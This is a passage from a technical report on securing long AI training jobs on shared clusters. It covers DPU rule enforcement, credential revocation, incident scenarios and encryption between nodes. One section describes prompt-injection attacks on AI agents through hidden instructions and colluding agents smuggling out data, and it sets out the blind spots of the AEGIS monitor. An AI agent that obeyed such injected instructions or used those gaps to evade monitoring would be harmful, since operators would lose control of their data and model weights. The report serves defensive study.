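The design therefore protects well against faulty programs and against a thief with one researcher's login, who stays confined to that researcher's processes and groups. It offers little protection if an intruder has full control of a node.

### Enforcement on NVIDIA DPUs

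Cloud providers that rent out whole servers can't rely on the node's operating system to enforce access rules, because the customer has root on it. NVIDIA's approach puts the rules on a DPU that the provider controls. The BlueField-3 DPU has 16 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and its own copy of Linux. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) is a guide to deploying these cards in what NVIDIA calls "Zero-Trust mode".

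At first, such DPUs mainly protected the connection between a server and the rest of the data centre. Traffic between GPUs on different servers used separate network cards. Sending it through the DPU would create a bottleneck. A server in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has four fabric connections of 1.6 terabits per second each, or 6.4 in total, while its BlueField-4 DPU can carry 0.8.

BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA presented in January 2026, avoids this by separating the control path from the data path inside the server. The DPU has a dedicated link to each of the server's ConnectX-9 fabric cards. The provider sends its rules to the DPU, which installs them on the cards, and the cards apply them in hardware as data passes. The customer can use the cards to send gradients but can't view or change their settings.

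NVIDIA made Astra part of a broader product in August 2026. NVIDIA calls the network that connects AI servers to users, storage and other services Scale-In, and it uses a BlueField-4 DPU in each server. One set of rules is meant to cover both this network and the GPU fabric, which have a combined bandwidth of 7.2 terabits per second per server. NVIDIA says that the DPU can also enforce file access rules, and that "tenant software cannot disable or bypass these controls."

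ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a live demonstration in which the DPU displayed the traffic on all of a server's fabric cards. In November, Albertson's *AI networking adds security* (2026) quoted NVIDIA's head of networking, Gilad Shainer, on another purpose, keeping AI agents inside their sandboxes.

NVIDIA's manual describes partition keys that separate tenants on InfiniBand. The company's argument at the conference that the GPU network can't be isolated from a tenant unless a DPU owns the data path is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits Ethernet fabrics better, where host software might otherwise configure the network card.

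These are a vendor's statements about its design. The available independent measurements concern older BlueField cards, mostly the BlueField-3, and they deal with speed:

- *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026) found that the small processors on the card's data path have about an eighth of the host's memory bandwidth. The tables that hold access rules also serve forwarding, tenant isolation and monitoring, so filling them for one purpose affects the others.
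- *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) traced the main bottleneck to the DPU's memory. Competing memory traffic reduced performance by 17 per cent.
- *TurboRetry* (2026) reports difficulty in achieving low delay and high throughput together when a DPU takes over network functions from the host.
- A load balancer that other researchers built for the BlueField-2 had limited performance on small flows, which the card's general processors handled alone. *XenoFlow* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the built-in hardware switch is good at rewriting packets.

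Together these results favour Astra's division of labour, in which general processors prepare the rules and fixed hardware applies them. They also favour one rule per job, since two million rules for pairs of nodes would compete with everything else for table space. The older figures may not apply to BlueField-4, which NVIDIA says has more processing power and four times the memory bandwidth.

None of these measurements tests the security claim that root on the host can't get around the rules. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) recalls that in 2025 researchers found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let programs escape their containers. A DPU runs complex software too, and an attacker who takes it over controls the rules for all the server's network cards. A malicious administrator with access to the provider's management software could do the same across the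 cluster.

Even if the rules hold, they don't protect a job from an intruder with root on one of its nodes. The fabric cards can stop the intruder from contacting other jobs, and the DPU can block an upload of weights to the internet, but the node remains a full member of its own job.

### When the decision point is down

A crash of the decision point has little immediate effect on a running job in the MIT and Slingshot designs, because the kernel at MIT continues to pass packets on connections it has recorded, and open Slingshot endpoints need no further approval. New access stops, however, because netid drops the packet if it doesn't get its answers in time. In the system built by Friese and colleagues, a job that requests the fabric can't start while the service that assigns network numbers is down.

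A training job that runs for weeks will probably need new access, because hardware failures force it to restart and reopen all its connections. If a node fails while the decision point is down, the job has to wait until the decision point is back up. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, 16,384 idle GPUs cost about $33,000 an hour.

Overload can have a similar effect. The kernel queue in the MIT design holds 1,024 packets by default, and the kernel drops new packets when the queue is full. If all 16,384 ranks tried to connect to one another at once, each node would receive about 65,500 requests. Ordinary connections retry automatically, so the job would more likely start late than fail.

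An outage can also leave access open after it should have ended. On Slingshot, a privileged program on each node removes a container's permission when the container stops. If that program isn't running, the permission stays in place. Similarly, an administrator can't use a crashed decision point to cut off a running job.

A system fails open if it allows requests it can't check, and fails closed if it rejects them. Failing open keeps expensive hardware in use and prevents an attacker from halting all new work by crashing the service that checks requests. But it also gives the attacker more reason to crash that service, since every request would then succeed. Watson and colleagues chose to fail closed for the rule that gives each Ray cluster its own virtual network. If Kubernetes can't apply the rule, it won't create the cluster, which might otherwise start without its own network. NVIDIA's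 provisioning software likewise won't hand over certain systems while their NVLink fabric is unhealthy.

Failing closed is better for new jobs, new users and rule changes, since a few hours' delay usually does little harm. Running jobs should keep the access they have. To handle restarts, which fall between these two cases, the scheduler could give each job a signed permit when it first starts, listing its owner, nodes and expiry time. Every node could verify the signature without contacting the decision point, so the job could restart during an outage. The permit would also have to list spare nodes so that the job could replace a failed one.

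An intruder who had taken over the job could also use such a permit, even after an administrator had decided to end the job's access. A permit valid for an hour limits that risk but is little help in an outage that lasts all night.

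## Checking and revoking access during jobs that run for weeks

A training job can outlast almost every credential used to start it. The researcher may change her password or leave, her Kerberos ticket may expire, and a node that seemed safe on the first day may turn out to have a flaw. Administrators can respond in several ways, which affect the job very differently.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on a running job |
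|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A credential reaches its end time | None, until something checks the credential again |
| Renewal | A service replaces a credential before it expires, ideally after repeating some checks | None if it succeeds |
| Revocation | Someone ends an access early | Depends on whether an enforcement point acts on the order |
| Re-attestation | A node supplies fresh signed evidence of its firmware and software | None directly, though a bad result may lead to revocation |
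| Termination | The scheduler kills the job's processes | Computation stops, and work since the last checkpoint is lost |

### Why a job outlives its login

The scheduler starts a job's processes separately from the researcher's login session, so they keep running after she logs out.

Slurm issues a credential for starting the job, and SchedMD's *slurm.conf* gives it a default lifetime of 120 seconds. That is long enough for a node to load the user's settings and run its preparation scripts, after which the job doesn't need the credential. Three weeks later, the job's processes still have the user ID that Slurm gave them at the start, and the node's kernel doesn't check whether that user still has an account.

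Disabling a former employee's account blocks new logins, and Slurm can also refuse new jobs from anyone who has no entry in its accounting records. With the "safe" option, Slurm won't kill a running job for exceeding a usage limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit after the job starts. Users generally want this protection, so an administrator who wants to stop the former employee's job should cancel it explicitly.

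Loss of file access doesn't end a job either. *Kerberos*, a guide for computer users at the Dutch university TU Delft, warns that programs get "Permission denied" errors once their tickets finally expire, but keep running until the user stops them. A training job in this state could compute for hours before trying and failing to save a checkpoint.

Long jobs can also delay security changes to the scheduler. Slurm has an option that makes stolen credentials harder to reuse, but SchedMD advises sites not to enable it until all jobs that began before the necessary upgrade have finished. Since version 24.05, Slurm's own authentication plugin can use several keys with expiry dates, so administrators can replace the cluster's shared key without restarting the whole cluster at once.

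### Renewable tickets

The designers of Kerberos had batch jobs in mind. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) explains that a thief who steals a ticket valid for weeks can use it for weeks. With short-lived tickets alone, a program would need constant access to the user's secret key to obtain new ones, which is an even greater risk.

A renewable Kerberos ticket has two end times. The current ticket expires at the first, usually within hours, and the program can keep exchanging it for a new one until the second. At each exchange, the Kerberos server may check a list of stolen tickets and refuse to renew one that is on it. For jobs waiting in a queue, Neuman describes postdated tickets, which stay inactive until the job starts. If someone reports the ticket stolen before then, the server won't activate it.

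When an administrator blocks renewal of a job's ticket, the job can keep its file access until the current ticket expires. Tickets at TU Delft last up to 10 hours, so access could continue for that long after the block.

The second end time is a problem for long training runs. TU Delft allows renewal for seven days, and MIT CSAIL's *Long-Running and Uninterrupted Sessions* describes tools that keep most users' sessions authenticated for up to 16 days. The owner of a 54-day run would have to re-enter her password several times.

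Some universities have found ways to keep jobs running after their Kerberos tickets would have expired, but these methods weaken security. TU Delft lets users install a keytab, a file containing a key derived from their password, which renews their tickets until they next change the password. Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Canada describes a similar method in *Kerberos, Home Directories, and You* and warns that anyone who obtains the keytab can use it to reach all the user's files. On its own cluster nodes, SFU doesn't use Kerberos for home directories because jobs may run for months. It relies instead on a locked server room and trusted administrators, which gives little protection if an intruder gains root on a node.

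Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, moved the long-lived secret off the machines that run jobs. *A Managed Tokens Service for Securely Keeping and Distributing Grid Tokens* (Bhat and Dykstra, 2025) describes a service that has run there since November 2022. A running job has a bearer token that lasts three hours and works for anyone who presents it. The scheduler's credential service uses a 28-day token to get replacements. The whole chain depends on a Kerberos credential that never has to expire, which the laboratory stores on a secure server. Someone who copies a token from a compute node can use it for three hours at most, but an intruder who stays on the node can collect each replacement as it arrives.

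### Certificates that replace themselves

Cloud services renew their credentials much more often. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that issues certificates under it. According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, these certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE issues new ones after reassessing the program and its environment. Nodes also have certificates, which rotate automatically as long as the node stays connected to the SPIRE server, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*.

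Access that depends on short-lived tokens can be revoked by refusing to issue new ones. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), a paper on the automated pipelines that build and release software, uses tokens that last 15 minutes and treats revocation as "denial of further issuance". No service has to cancel tokens already in circulation, but a revoked program may keep its access for up to 15 minutes. The delay can be much longer in other systems. According to SPIRL's documentation on *signing key rotation*, its bearer tokens stay valid for their full lifetime, 24 hours by default, even after an operator stops trusting the key that signed them.

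Hourly renewal would put little load on a certificate service. For a job with 16,384 ranks it takes

16,384 / 3,600 ≈ 4.6 requests per second.

Because the ranks all start together, their renewals would tend to coincide. SPIRL spreads out some surges with a random delay of up to 60 seconds. The same delay here would produce about 273 requests per second for one minute, which is still a small load for a central service.

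The harder problem is that open connections continue on the previous certificate after a renewal, according to *Credential lifecycle management* from Aembit, another vendor. If ranks check certificates only when they connect, refusing to renew a certificate won't disconnect the rank that holds it. Revoking access then requires acting on traffic, such as by removing the node from its network partition.

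The job could instead close its connections and reopen them on a schedule. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, reports that starting all of a job's NCCL connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If the software could reconnect without repeating the rest of its start-up, reconnecting every hour would therefore take about 0.5 per cent of the smaller job's time and 5.6 per cent of the larger one's. Reconnecting once a day would take less than 0.3 per cent of either job's time.

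### Signals of a changed risk

Expiry and renewal happen on a schedule, but a dismissal or a theft can happen at any time. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard way for one service to notify others of such events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer meets policy, and a change in risk level (low, medium or high). A service that receives one of these messages can reduce access in response.

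Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the foundation has approved CAEP and two related specifications as final. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the adopters. These companies cover office identities and devices well, but none of those listed makes cluster schedulers.

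A cluster operator would probably have to write the software that connects security messages to the job scheduler. It could respond to a revoked session by blocking new jobs from that user, and to a device message by telling Slurm to stop assigning work to that node. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) includes use cases for both messages, as well as for changed credentials. Automatically terminating jobs is harder to justify, because one mistaken message could stop thousands of GPUs. For example, a rise in a researcher's risk level to medium is a reason to review her job rather than kill it.

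### Restarts as moments to check

Large jobs stop often anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained a model on up to 16,384 GPUs. The job had 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 unexpected. On average that is one every

54 × 24 / 466 ≈ 2.8 hours.

Checking the owner, the nodes and the credentials during each restart adds seconds to a delay that would happen anyway. The checks have to run automatically. Meta needed significant manual work for only three of the interruptions, so there may be nobody available to approve most restarts.

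Stopping a healthy job just to check it is more expensive. If the stop costs 25 minutes, a job of this size loses

16,384 × 25/60 ≈ 6,800 GPU-hours,

or about $13,700 at the two dollars per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Meta's own average was lower: it reported more than 90 per cent effective training time, which implies that an interruption cost less than 17 minutes. One 25-minute stop takes only 0.03 per cent of a 54-day run, so it is affordable in an emergency. A stop every hour would take 42 per cent of the time.

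The gaps between interruptions averaged 2.8 hours, but if interruptions were independent and random, about six gaps would last more than 12 hours, and the longest would probably be around 19. Smaller jobs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on reducing interruptions, cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. A policy that relies on restarts to trigger access checks therefore also needs a limit on how long each check remains valid. With a 24-hour limit, a job like Llama 3's would almost never need a forced stop.

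Newer figures show that individual servers have become more reliable while clusters have grown. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate for Llama 3's unexpected interruptions was about 3.8, with eight GPUs per server. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes, while Lablup cites an estimate of roughly 30 minutes. A full restart at that size can take 10 minutes, so failures every 18 minutes would leave only eight minutes of training between them.

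Meta's solution is to avoid full restarts, which makes restarts less useful as a security check. It divides the job into replicas of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the others continue. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent. With 25 replicas of 4,000 GPUs, each replica would restart about every seven and a half hours on average, but the whole job would never be checked at once.

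Faster recovery methods can also bypass access checks. In Meta's design, a recovering replica copies the current model state directly from GPUs in healthy replicas, so a check at the storage server would not cover the transfer. Many operators keep spare GPUs, so a job can replace a failed node without returning all its nodes to the scheduler. If access is checked only when the scheduler allocates nodes, the nodes that stay in the job would not be rechecked.

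Before a job starts, Slurm can run a script called a prolog on each node, which is a natural place for a security check. *Insure prolog runs on job rqueue*, an old change to Slurm's code by Jette, fixed a bug that let restarted jobs bypass this script. If a job restarted within 1,200 seconds, the nodes it had used before would skip the prolog because Slurm still counted the job as active. The fix made such jobs wait until the old credential had expired. Operators who rely on checks at restart should test that the checks run on every node, including after a partial recovery.

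### Day 9: the company dismisses the researcher

The next three cases assume a 54-day job on 16,384 GPUs that fails as often as Llama 3's training run did. On day 9, the company dismisses the person who launched the job.

As soon as HR confirms an employee's dismissal, the identity management team should revoke her own access, including her logins, open sessions, SSH keys, and permission to submit jobs and read checkpoints. It should not wait for the training team's approval.

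An employee's training job may continue after she loses access, because it belongs to the company. But if the job runs under her account, revoking her access may damage it. With tickets like TU Delft's, the job would lose access to its files within 10 hours of the last renewal. It would keep running on the GPUs but couldn't save its progress, and the next hardware failure would erase everything since the last good checkpoint.

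An administrator can't simply assign a running process to a different user, so the clean solution is to save a checkpoint and restart the job under a project account. This would use at most about 6,800 GPU-hours, and much less if the administrator can wait for the next hardware failure. It is better to give each project its own account from the start, as Fermilab does for its experiments.

When a run's owner leaves, the manager responsible for the model should decide whether the run continues and name a new owner. This can be urgent, because a restart check that looks up the original owner will reject the job at the next failure, which on average is less than three hours away. A one-day grace period would prevent a routine dismissal from stopping the run overnight.

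If the company suspects sabotage, the decision should pass to the security team. Disabling the researcher's account doesn't stop her code, which is still running on every node with access to the weights and could secretly upload them. The team should stop the job, preserve the code and recent checkpoints as evidence, and restart only from a checkpoint it has reason to trust.

### Day 20: some nodes have a firmware flaw

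On day 20 a manufacturer announces a serious flaw in a firmware version that 100 of the 2,048 nodes are running. The scheduler should immediately stop assigning new jobs to those nodes.

Operators may be able to find the vulnerable nodes without interrupting anything. Each node's start-up evidence identifies its firmware, so they can compare the stored records with a new list of approved versions. Fresh evidence would add little, because the fingerprints would normally match whether or not anyone had exploited the flaw. If the flaw is in the firmware that records the fingerprints, even the recorded version may be false, and operators will need another source, such as their maintenance records.

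Whether the training job may continue depends on how an attacker could use the flaw. If the attacker first needs physical access or root on the node, waiting for the next restart is usually reasonable. If another tenant could exploit it over the network, or attacks have already begun, the job should stop, because losing 25 minutes of training is better than losing the weights.

When waiting is acceptable, operators can replace the nodes in batches. With 20 unaffected spares, for example, they can swap in all 20 at the next interruption, then patch and restart the nodes they removed. Those nodes provide fresh attestation before becoming spares. If operators finish each batch before the next interruption, replacing all 100 nodes takes five interruptions, or about 14 hours.

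Interrupting a long training job is close to ordinary practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that automated maintenance, including firmware and kernel upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day, and *TrainMover* lists urgent security patches among the usual causes of interruptions. With Meta's newer design, operators could take one replica out at a time while the rest continued training.

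The security team should judge the severity and set a deadline, and the cluster's operators should choose the order of repairs. The training team can ask for more time, but it shouldn't be able to grant itself an exception on a shared cluster, because other tenants would share the risk.

### Day 30: someone steals a storage credential

On day 30 the company learns that an outsider has copied the credential the job uses to read and write checkpoints. The storage service should immediately reject that credential and close any sessions that used it.

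Waiting for a stolen credential to expire would be far too slow. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 1.1 terabytes during the life of a 15-minute token, and 13.5 terabytes during the three hours of a Fermilab bearer token. Either is more than five times the size of Solar Open's weights. Short lifetimes limit how long the thief can return for later checkpoints, but protecting the first checkpoint requires other measures, such as limits on where the credential works and how much data can leave the network.

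The GPUs may continue to train, because gradient exchanges don't use the storage credential, but the job needs a new storage credential before its next checkpoint. On the cluster Lablup studied, checkpoints were about two and a half hours apart. If the new credential isn't ready in time, each node can keep its share of the checkpoint in main memory or on a local disk, though a node failure could then destroy part of the checkpoint.

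A job can also have separate credentials for writing new checkpoints and reading old ones. It writes throughout the run but reads mainly at restarts, so a thief who stole the regularly used write credential could not download the model. If the stolen credential allowed writing, the team must also check that nobody has altered the saved checkpoints before restarting from one.

The security engineer on duty should be able to revoke the credential without asking anyone, because a delay of minutes may be enough to lose the model. This is easier to accept if every job has its own credential, since revoking a shared one stops every job that uses it from saving, and the engineer may hesitate. If the replacement credential is late, the training team decides whether to pause the run.

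### Watching what a program does

None of these mechanisms detects a hijacked program that still has valid credentials, such as an AI agent that follows instructions hidden in a file. *Attestation is All You Need* presents a system called AEGIS that checks an agent's actions instead of its identity. AEGIS has four parts:

1. The constraint manager holds a signed profile for each agent, tied to its Slurm job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with.
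2. A monitor in each node's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, makes network connections, sends data or starts programs. Every second it sends a signed report.
3. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile. It also looks for combinations of agents, such as one writing to a file that another then reads.
4. An enforcement program responds through Slurm. Depending on severity, it slows the agent, removes its file access, suspends the job, or kills it and revokes its credentials.

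The tests of AEGIS covered four kinds of attack: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary directory for another job on the same node, instructions returned by a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection.

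AEGIS also raised no alarms during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, one of them a machine-learning pipeline. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the actions were representative, the false-alarm rate could still be about 7 per cent, which would be intolerable if an alarm could stop a training run.

The same people wrote the attacks, legitimate tasks and profiles used to test AEGIS, so the tests mainly show that the design works when the profile is right. AEGIS doesn't flag an attack as a violation if the profile fails to rule it out, and the researchers say high-security sites need people to review profiles, including those drafted by a language model. In a controlled test, AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks without an optional list of known malicious instructions, which is off by default. The deployed version ran on a single node without a GPU workload, and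 the results for larger numbers of agents come from simulated tests.

AEGIS does not cover intruders with root access. It assumes that the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler can be trusted, so someone who controls the node could send it false reports. It would also miss most of what a training job does, because RDMA transfers bypass the kernel calls it monitors. It could detect a rank opening a checkpoint or connecting to an unfamiliar address, but not the gradients that the rank sends to its neighbours.

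Such monitoring cannot replace re-authentication, because the two controls detect different things. The general NIST control for re-authentication, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, concerns people. An organisation may ask users to log in again after a fixed time, or when their roles or credentials change. The draft overlay for supercomputers lets operators relax this for long jobs. If an operator relied on monitoring instead, AEGIS would have nothing to detect on day 9, because the dismissed researcher's job behaves exactly as it did on day 8. On day 30, AEGIS could catch a thief who used the stolen credential through a monitored agent, but not one who used it from a computer elsewhere.

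When a job's owner is asleep or has left, the closest equivalent to a new login is an automatic check that the owner still has the right to run the job. The scheduler can make this check every hour without contacting the owner or pausing the GPUs. Monitoring is a useful addition because it may reveal that someone has taken over the program since the last check, which would go undetected even if the owner logged in again.

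## One trusted enclave or verification at every node

A gateway can guard a training job's nodes as a group and let them exchange data freely with one another, or each node can check every other node before accepting anything from it. The guarded group is called a trust enclave. PyTorch, NCCL and MUNGE were designed for enclaves, and there is a serious argument that a training job needs nothing stricter.

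### What each design requires

SP 800-207 itself allows enclaves. In one deployment it describes, the gateway stands at the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre, instead of in front of each one. The gateway checks requests as they enter, but not what happens afterwards. Rose and colleagues consider this useful for resources that together serve a single business function, and for old systems that can't communicate with a gateway of their own. A training job fits both descriptions, because its nodes serve one purpose and no proxy can handle their RDMA traffic.

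They also admit that the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may see resources they have no right to use. On a cluster, a researcher with access for a ten-minute test could find the open ports of another team's month-long run.

Other passages in SP 800-207 are stricter. Machines should always act as if an attacker were on the network, which includes authenticating all connections and encrypting all traffic. Gateways that guard small groups of resources should also adapt as threats and workflows change. SP 800-207 calls simple firewalls that can't do this "a very poor choice". Jobs on a cluster start and end all day, so a boundary set up once by hand would not meet the requirement to adapt.

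Verification at every node asks more of two nodes before they exchange data:

- Each has its own identity, which the other verifies.
- Each has recent evidence of the other's firmware and software.
- A policy allows this pair to communicate for this purpose.
- The data travels under a key that only these two nodes have, so a third can neither read nor forge it.

Membership in the same job may be one factor in the policy, but it is not enough on its own. The checks happen when a connection opens and at intervals afterwards, not at each write.

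### Enclaves of different sizes

An enclave can be smaller than a cluster. A cloud provider might create one for each tenant, which keeps customers apart but could leave a hundred researchers from one tenant inside the same boundary.

A per-job enclave lasts only as long as the job. Ultra Ethernet, a new open standard for AI and supercomputer networks, has this idea built in. According to SemiAnalysis, a trusted service creates each job and assigns it endpoints, which are the parts of network cards that send and receive data. An endpoint can communicate only with endpoints that have the same job number.

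A third option is to treat each rack as an enclave, since a rack may hold 72 GPUs in a single NVLink domain. But rack boundaries rarely match job boundaries. Two small jobs in one rack would trust each other, and a job on 16,384 GPUs would span 228 racks and need authorization for all traffic between them. With a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, up to 28.8 terabits per second could cross a rack's boundary. That is far too much for an ordinary firewall, so the network cards or switches would have to enforce the boundary.

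Broadcom (2026), which makes network chips, observes that designers of AI processors are already choosing different protocols for the short links inside the rack. A single encryption standard is therefore unlikely to cover those links soon.

### The case for the enclave

The argument for enclaves has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The nodes of a job run the same code with the same rights.
2. Checks between them add cost but little protection.
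3. Operators can guard the boundary well.
4. So the job, or the whole cluster, is the right unit of trust.

#### Same code, same rights

This is a fair description of a simple job. If 60 nodes run one program for one researcher, a policy engine would return the same decision for each node, so querying it 60 times adds nothing.

Treating a training job as one trusted enclave is less accurate when jobs share nodes, because one operating system then serves users with different rights. Storage servers are also outside the job and serve all users. Within some training jobs, nodes need different levels of access. In reinforcement learning, for example, a few nodes may run code that the model has written, and those nodes don't need to write to the memory of the nodes that hold the weights.

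The premise also describes the job as its owner submitted it. After a break-in, however, the compromised node runs the intruder's code while keeping the same rights as the other nodes.

#### Little protection for the cost

Whether checks between nodes would stop an intruder depends on how the job divides the model. In a job like Solar Open's, where every node receives all the weights during each pass, an intruder with root on any node gets the whole model from legitimate traffic. Identity checks would not prevent this, because the node's identity is genuine. They also would not stop a genuine member from sending a false gradient.

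Suppose a job divides a model's layers in sequence among 16 groups of nodes. The groups pass one another intermediate results but no weights, so ordinary traffic would give the intruder at most a sixteenth of the model. But in a job-wide enclave with PyTorch's usual settings, the intruder could run code on nodes in the other 15 groups and collect the rest. Checks at each node could prevent much of this if nodes accepted only the connections their place in the job requires.

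Giving each node its own identity also helps after a break-in, because operators can trace bad data to the node that sent it and exclude that node without replacing a secret on all the others. I therefore don't consider the protection negligible. But when a model is split in the simplest way, those who favor a single enclave are largely right about the weights.

#### A boundary that operators can guard

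A training job has little reason to connect to outside networks. It reads its data from local storage and saves its checkpoints there, so operators can block most outbound connections and watch the rest closely. This is much harder on an office network, where employees browse the web and send files to customers.

Some threats start inside the enclave. Every job brings in software packages, administrators already have access, and on a rented cluster the provider's staff can physically reach the machines. A gateway at the edge doesn't detect any of these people or programs arriving, although it may still detect data leaving.

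#### The job or the cluster

The conclusion treats the job and the cluster as the same enclave. They nearly are when one run occupies 60 of a cluster's 63 nodes, but not on a national machine shared by many projects. There, the nodes running one project's job have a common owner and purpose, which they don't share with the nodes running another project's job. The premises therefore support trust within a job but not between jobs.

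### What checks between nodes would cost

The usual objection to verification at every node is that a cluster would have to make too many decisions, encryption would slow the fabric, and network cards couldn't store enough keys.

The number of decisions is no obstacle as long as the policy service approves connections instead of individual writes.

#### Encryption

The available figures for InfiniBand are old. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) tested software encryption on the main processor with a standard set of scientific programs. The overhead was 18 per cent with the fastest of three encryption libraries and 29 per cent with the slowest. The paper concluded that such overhead may not be prohibitive in practice, but 18 per cent would add almost ten days to a 54-day training run. The overhead could well be higher on a GPU cluster,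 since gradients would have to pass through the main processor, which RDMA is designed to avoid.

Moving encryption to the network card removes that detour. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) tested this on RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet. Encrypting on the card gave much lower delay and higher throughput than encrypting on the server's processor, although part of the gap came from how the test alerted the processor to waiting data. The paper also mentions a specialised secure RDMA protocol that reached 25 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of what a 400-gigabit card can send.

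*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) tests encryption of RDMA traffic in programmable switches. It measures packet loss as well as speed, because lost packets can disrupt RDMA transfers. Encrypting in the switch means operators have to trust it, and data is readable on the cable between the node and the switch.

Ultra Ethernet puts encryption in the network card from the start. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes encryption engines from the chip designer Rambus for speeds up to 1.6 terabits per second, which would match the fabric connections in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers. The article promotes Rambus's products, and the figure is a design rate, not a cluster measurement. The article also describes IPsec, an older method of encrypting network traffic, as still relevant for RoCE.

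If the hardware keeps up, encryption adds little overhead. It adds at most 32 bytes to each Ultra Ethernet packet, or 0.8 per cent of a packet that carries 4,096 bytes of data. The added delay matters more for small messages. If encryption and decryption together added 0.2 microseconds, that would be about 6 per cent of the 3.11 microseconds a small message took on Isambard-AI, but only 0.5 per cent of the 42 microseconds it takes to send a two-megabyte piece of a gradient.

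Software encryption is therefore too slow for gradient traffic, but encryption in the network card is probably fast enough. Measurements from a large training run with encryption turned on would be better evidence than any of these figures.

#### Keys

Storing the keys is harder. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) considers ordinary point-to-point encryption difficult to deploy on large clusters because each card has to store a key and other session data for every partner. If each of 16,384 cards communicated with all the others, the keys alone would take up

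16,383 × 32 bytes ≈ 524 kilobytes

on each card. That is trivial for a server but substantial for the fast memory in a network card, which also has to hold routes and access rules.

Few jobs need a key for every pair of cards. In a ring, each card communicates with only two others, so pairwise keys are feasible. They are awkward for models whose ranks all send data to one another, such as mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network.

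### One key for each job

The consortium's answer is to let a group of endpoints use a common key. It calls the group a secure domain, and the domain can be a single job. Encryption is optional. When an operator turns it on, it works roughly like this:

1. A management service creates a domain for the job and gives the domain key to each member's network card.
2. The sending card encrypts the data, either with the domain key or with a key that it calculates from the domain key and its own address.
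3. It adds a 16-byte tag, calculated from the packet's contents and headers.
4. The receiving card calculates the same key and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, it drops the packet.

Step 4 rejects forged packets from other jobs, which fixes one of the main weaknesses that *ReDMArk* found in older RDMA. The consortium credits that study as an inspiration.

Keys need frequent replacement at these speeds. The consortium limits each key to between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. A 400-gigabit card sending 4,096-byte packets at full speed would reach that limit in 11 seconds to 33 minutes. The cards can calculate new keys from a packet counter without contacting the management service. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) adds that two cards must close and reopen an encrypted connection after two billion packets, which takes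 under three minutes at the same speed. Reopening the connection prevents an attacker from replaying old packets, but it doesn't recheck the node's software or the job's owner.

The design also lets the management service remove a node from a running job by sending a new key to every other member. The cards accept both keys during a short transition, then reject packets under the old one. The remaining nodes can continue to exchange data throughout. The expelled node may still be able to send packets during the transition, but it can't read those that use the new key. The new key has to be independent of the old one, or an intruder who has extracted the old key could work out the new one.

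The consortium calls this a "zero trust" architecture, meaning that the endpoints don't trust the switches between them, though they do trust one another. Under its specification, processes in the same job have no security isolation from each other, so each job is an enclave with encryption at its boundary. Several jobs may also share one domain, which makes the enclave larger.

The consortium assumes that an uncompromised part of the network card and its kernel driver assigns job numbers and security settings, and it places attacks on that part outside its threat model. But an intruder with root on a node can attack the driver. The domain keys should stay inside the card's trusted hardware, which is a clear improvement on MUNGE, where root can read the key, but one extracted key would still expose a whole domain. Administrators may also keep a domain's settings between runs to save start-up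 time, and an intruder on a node that still has them might be able to join the next run.

Attestation is left to each vendor and operator, so a cluster could encrypt every packet without any node having evidence of what software is running on the nodes it communicates with.

The standard is still young. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) describe the July revision as mainly corrections and clarifications, with support for faster links. Existing clusters that use other fabrics need new hardware to adopt the standard.

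### Isambard-AI

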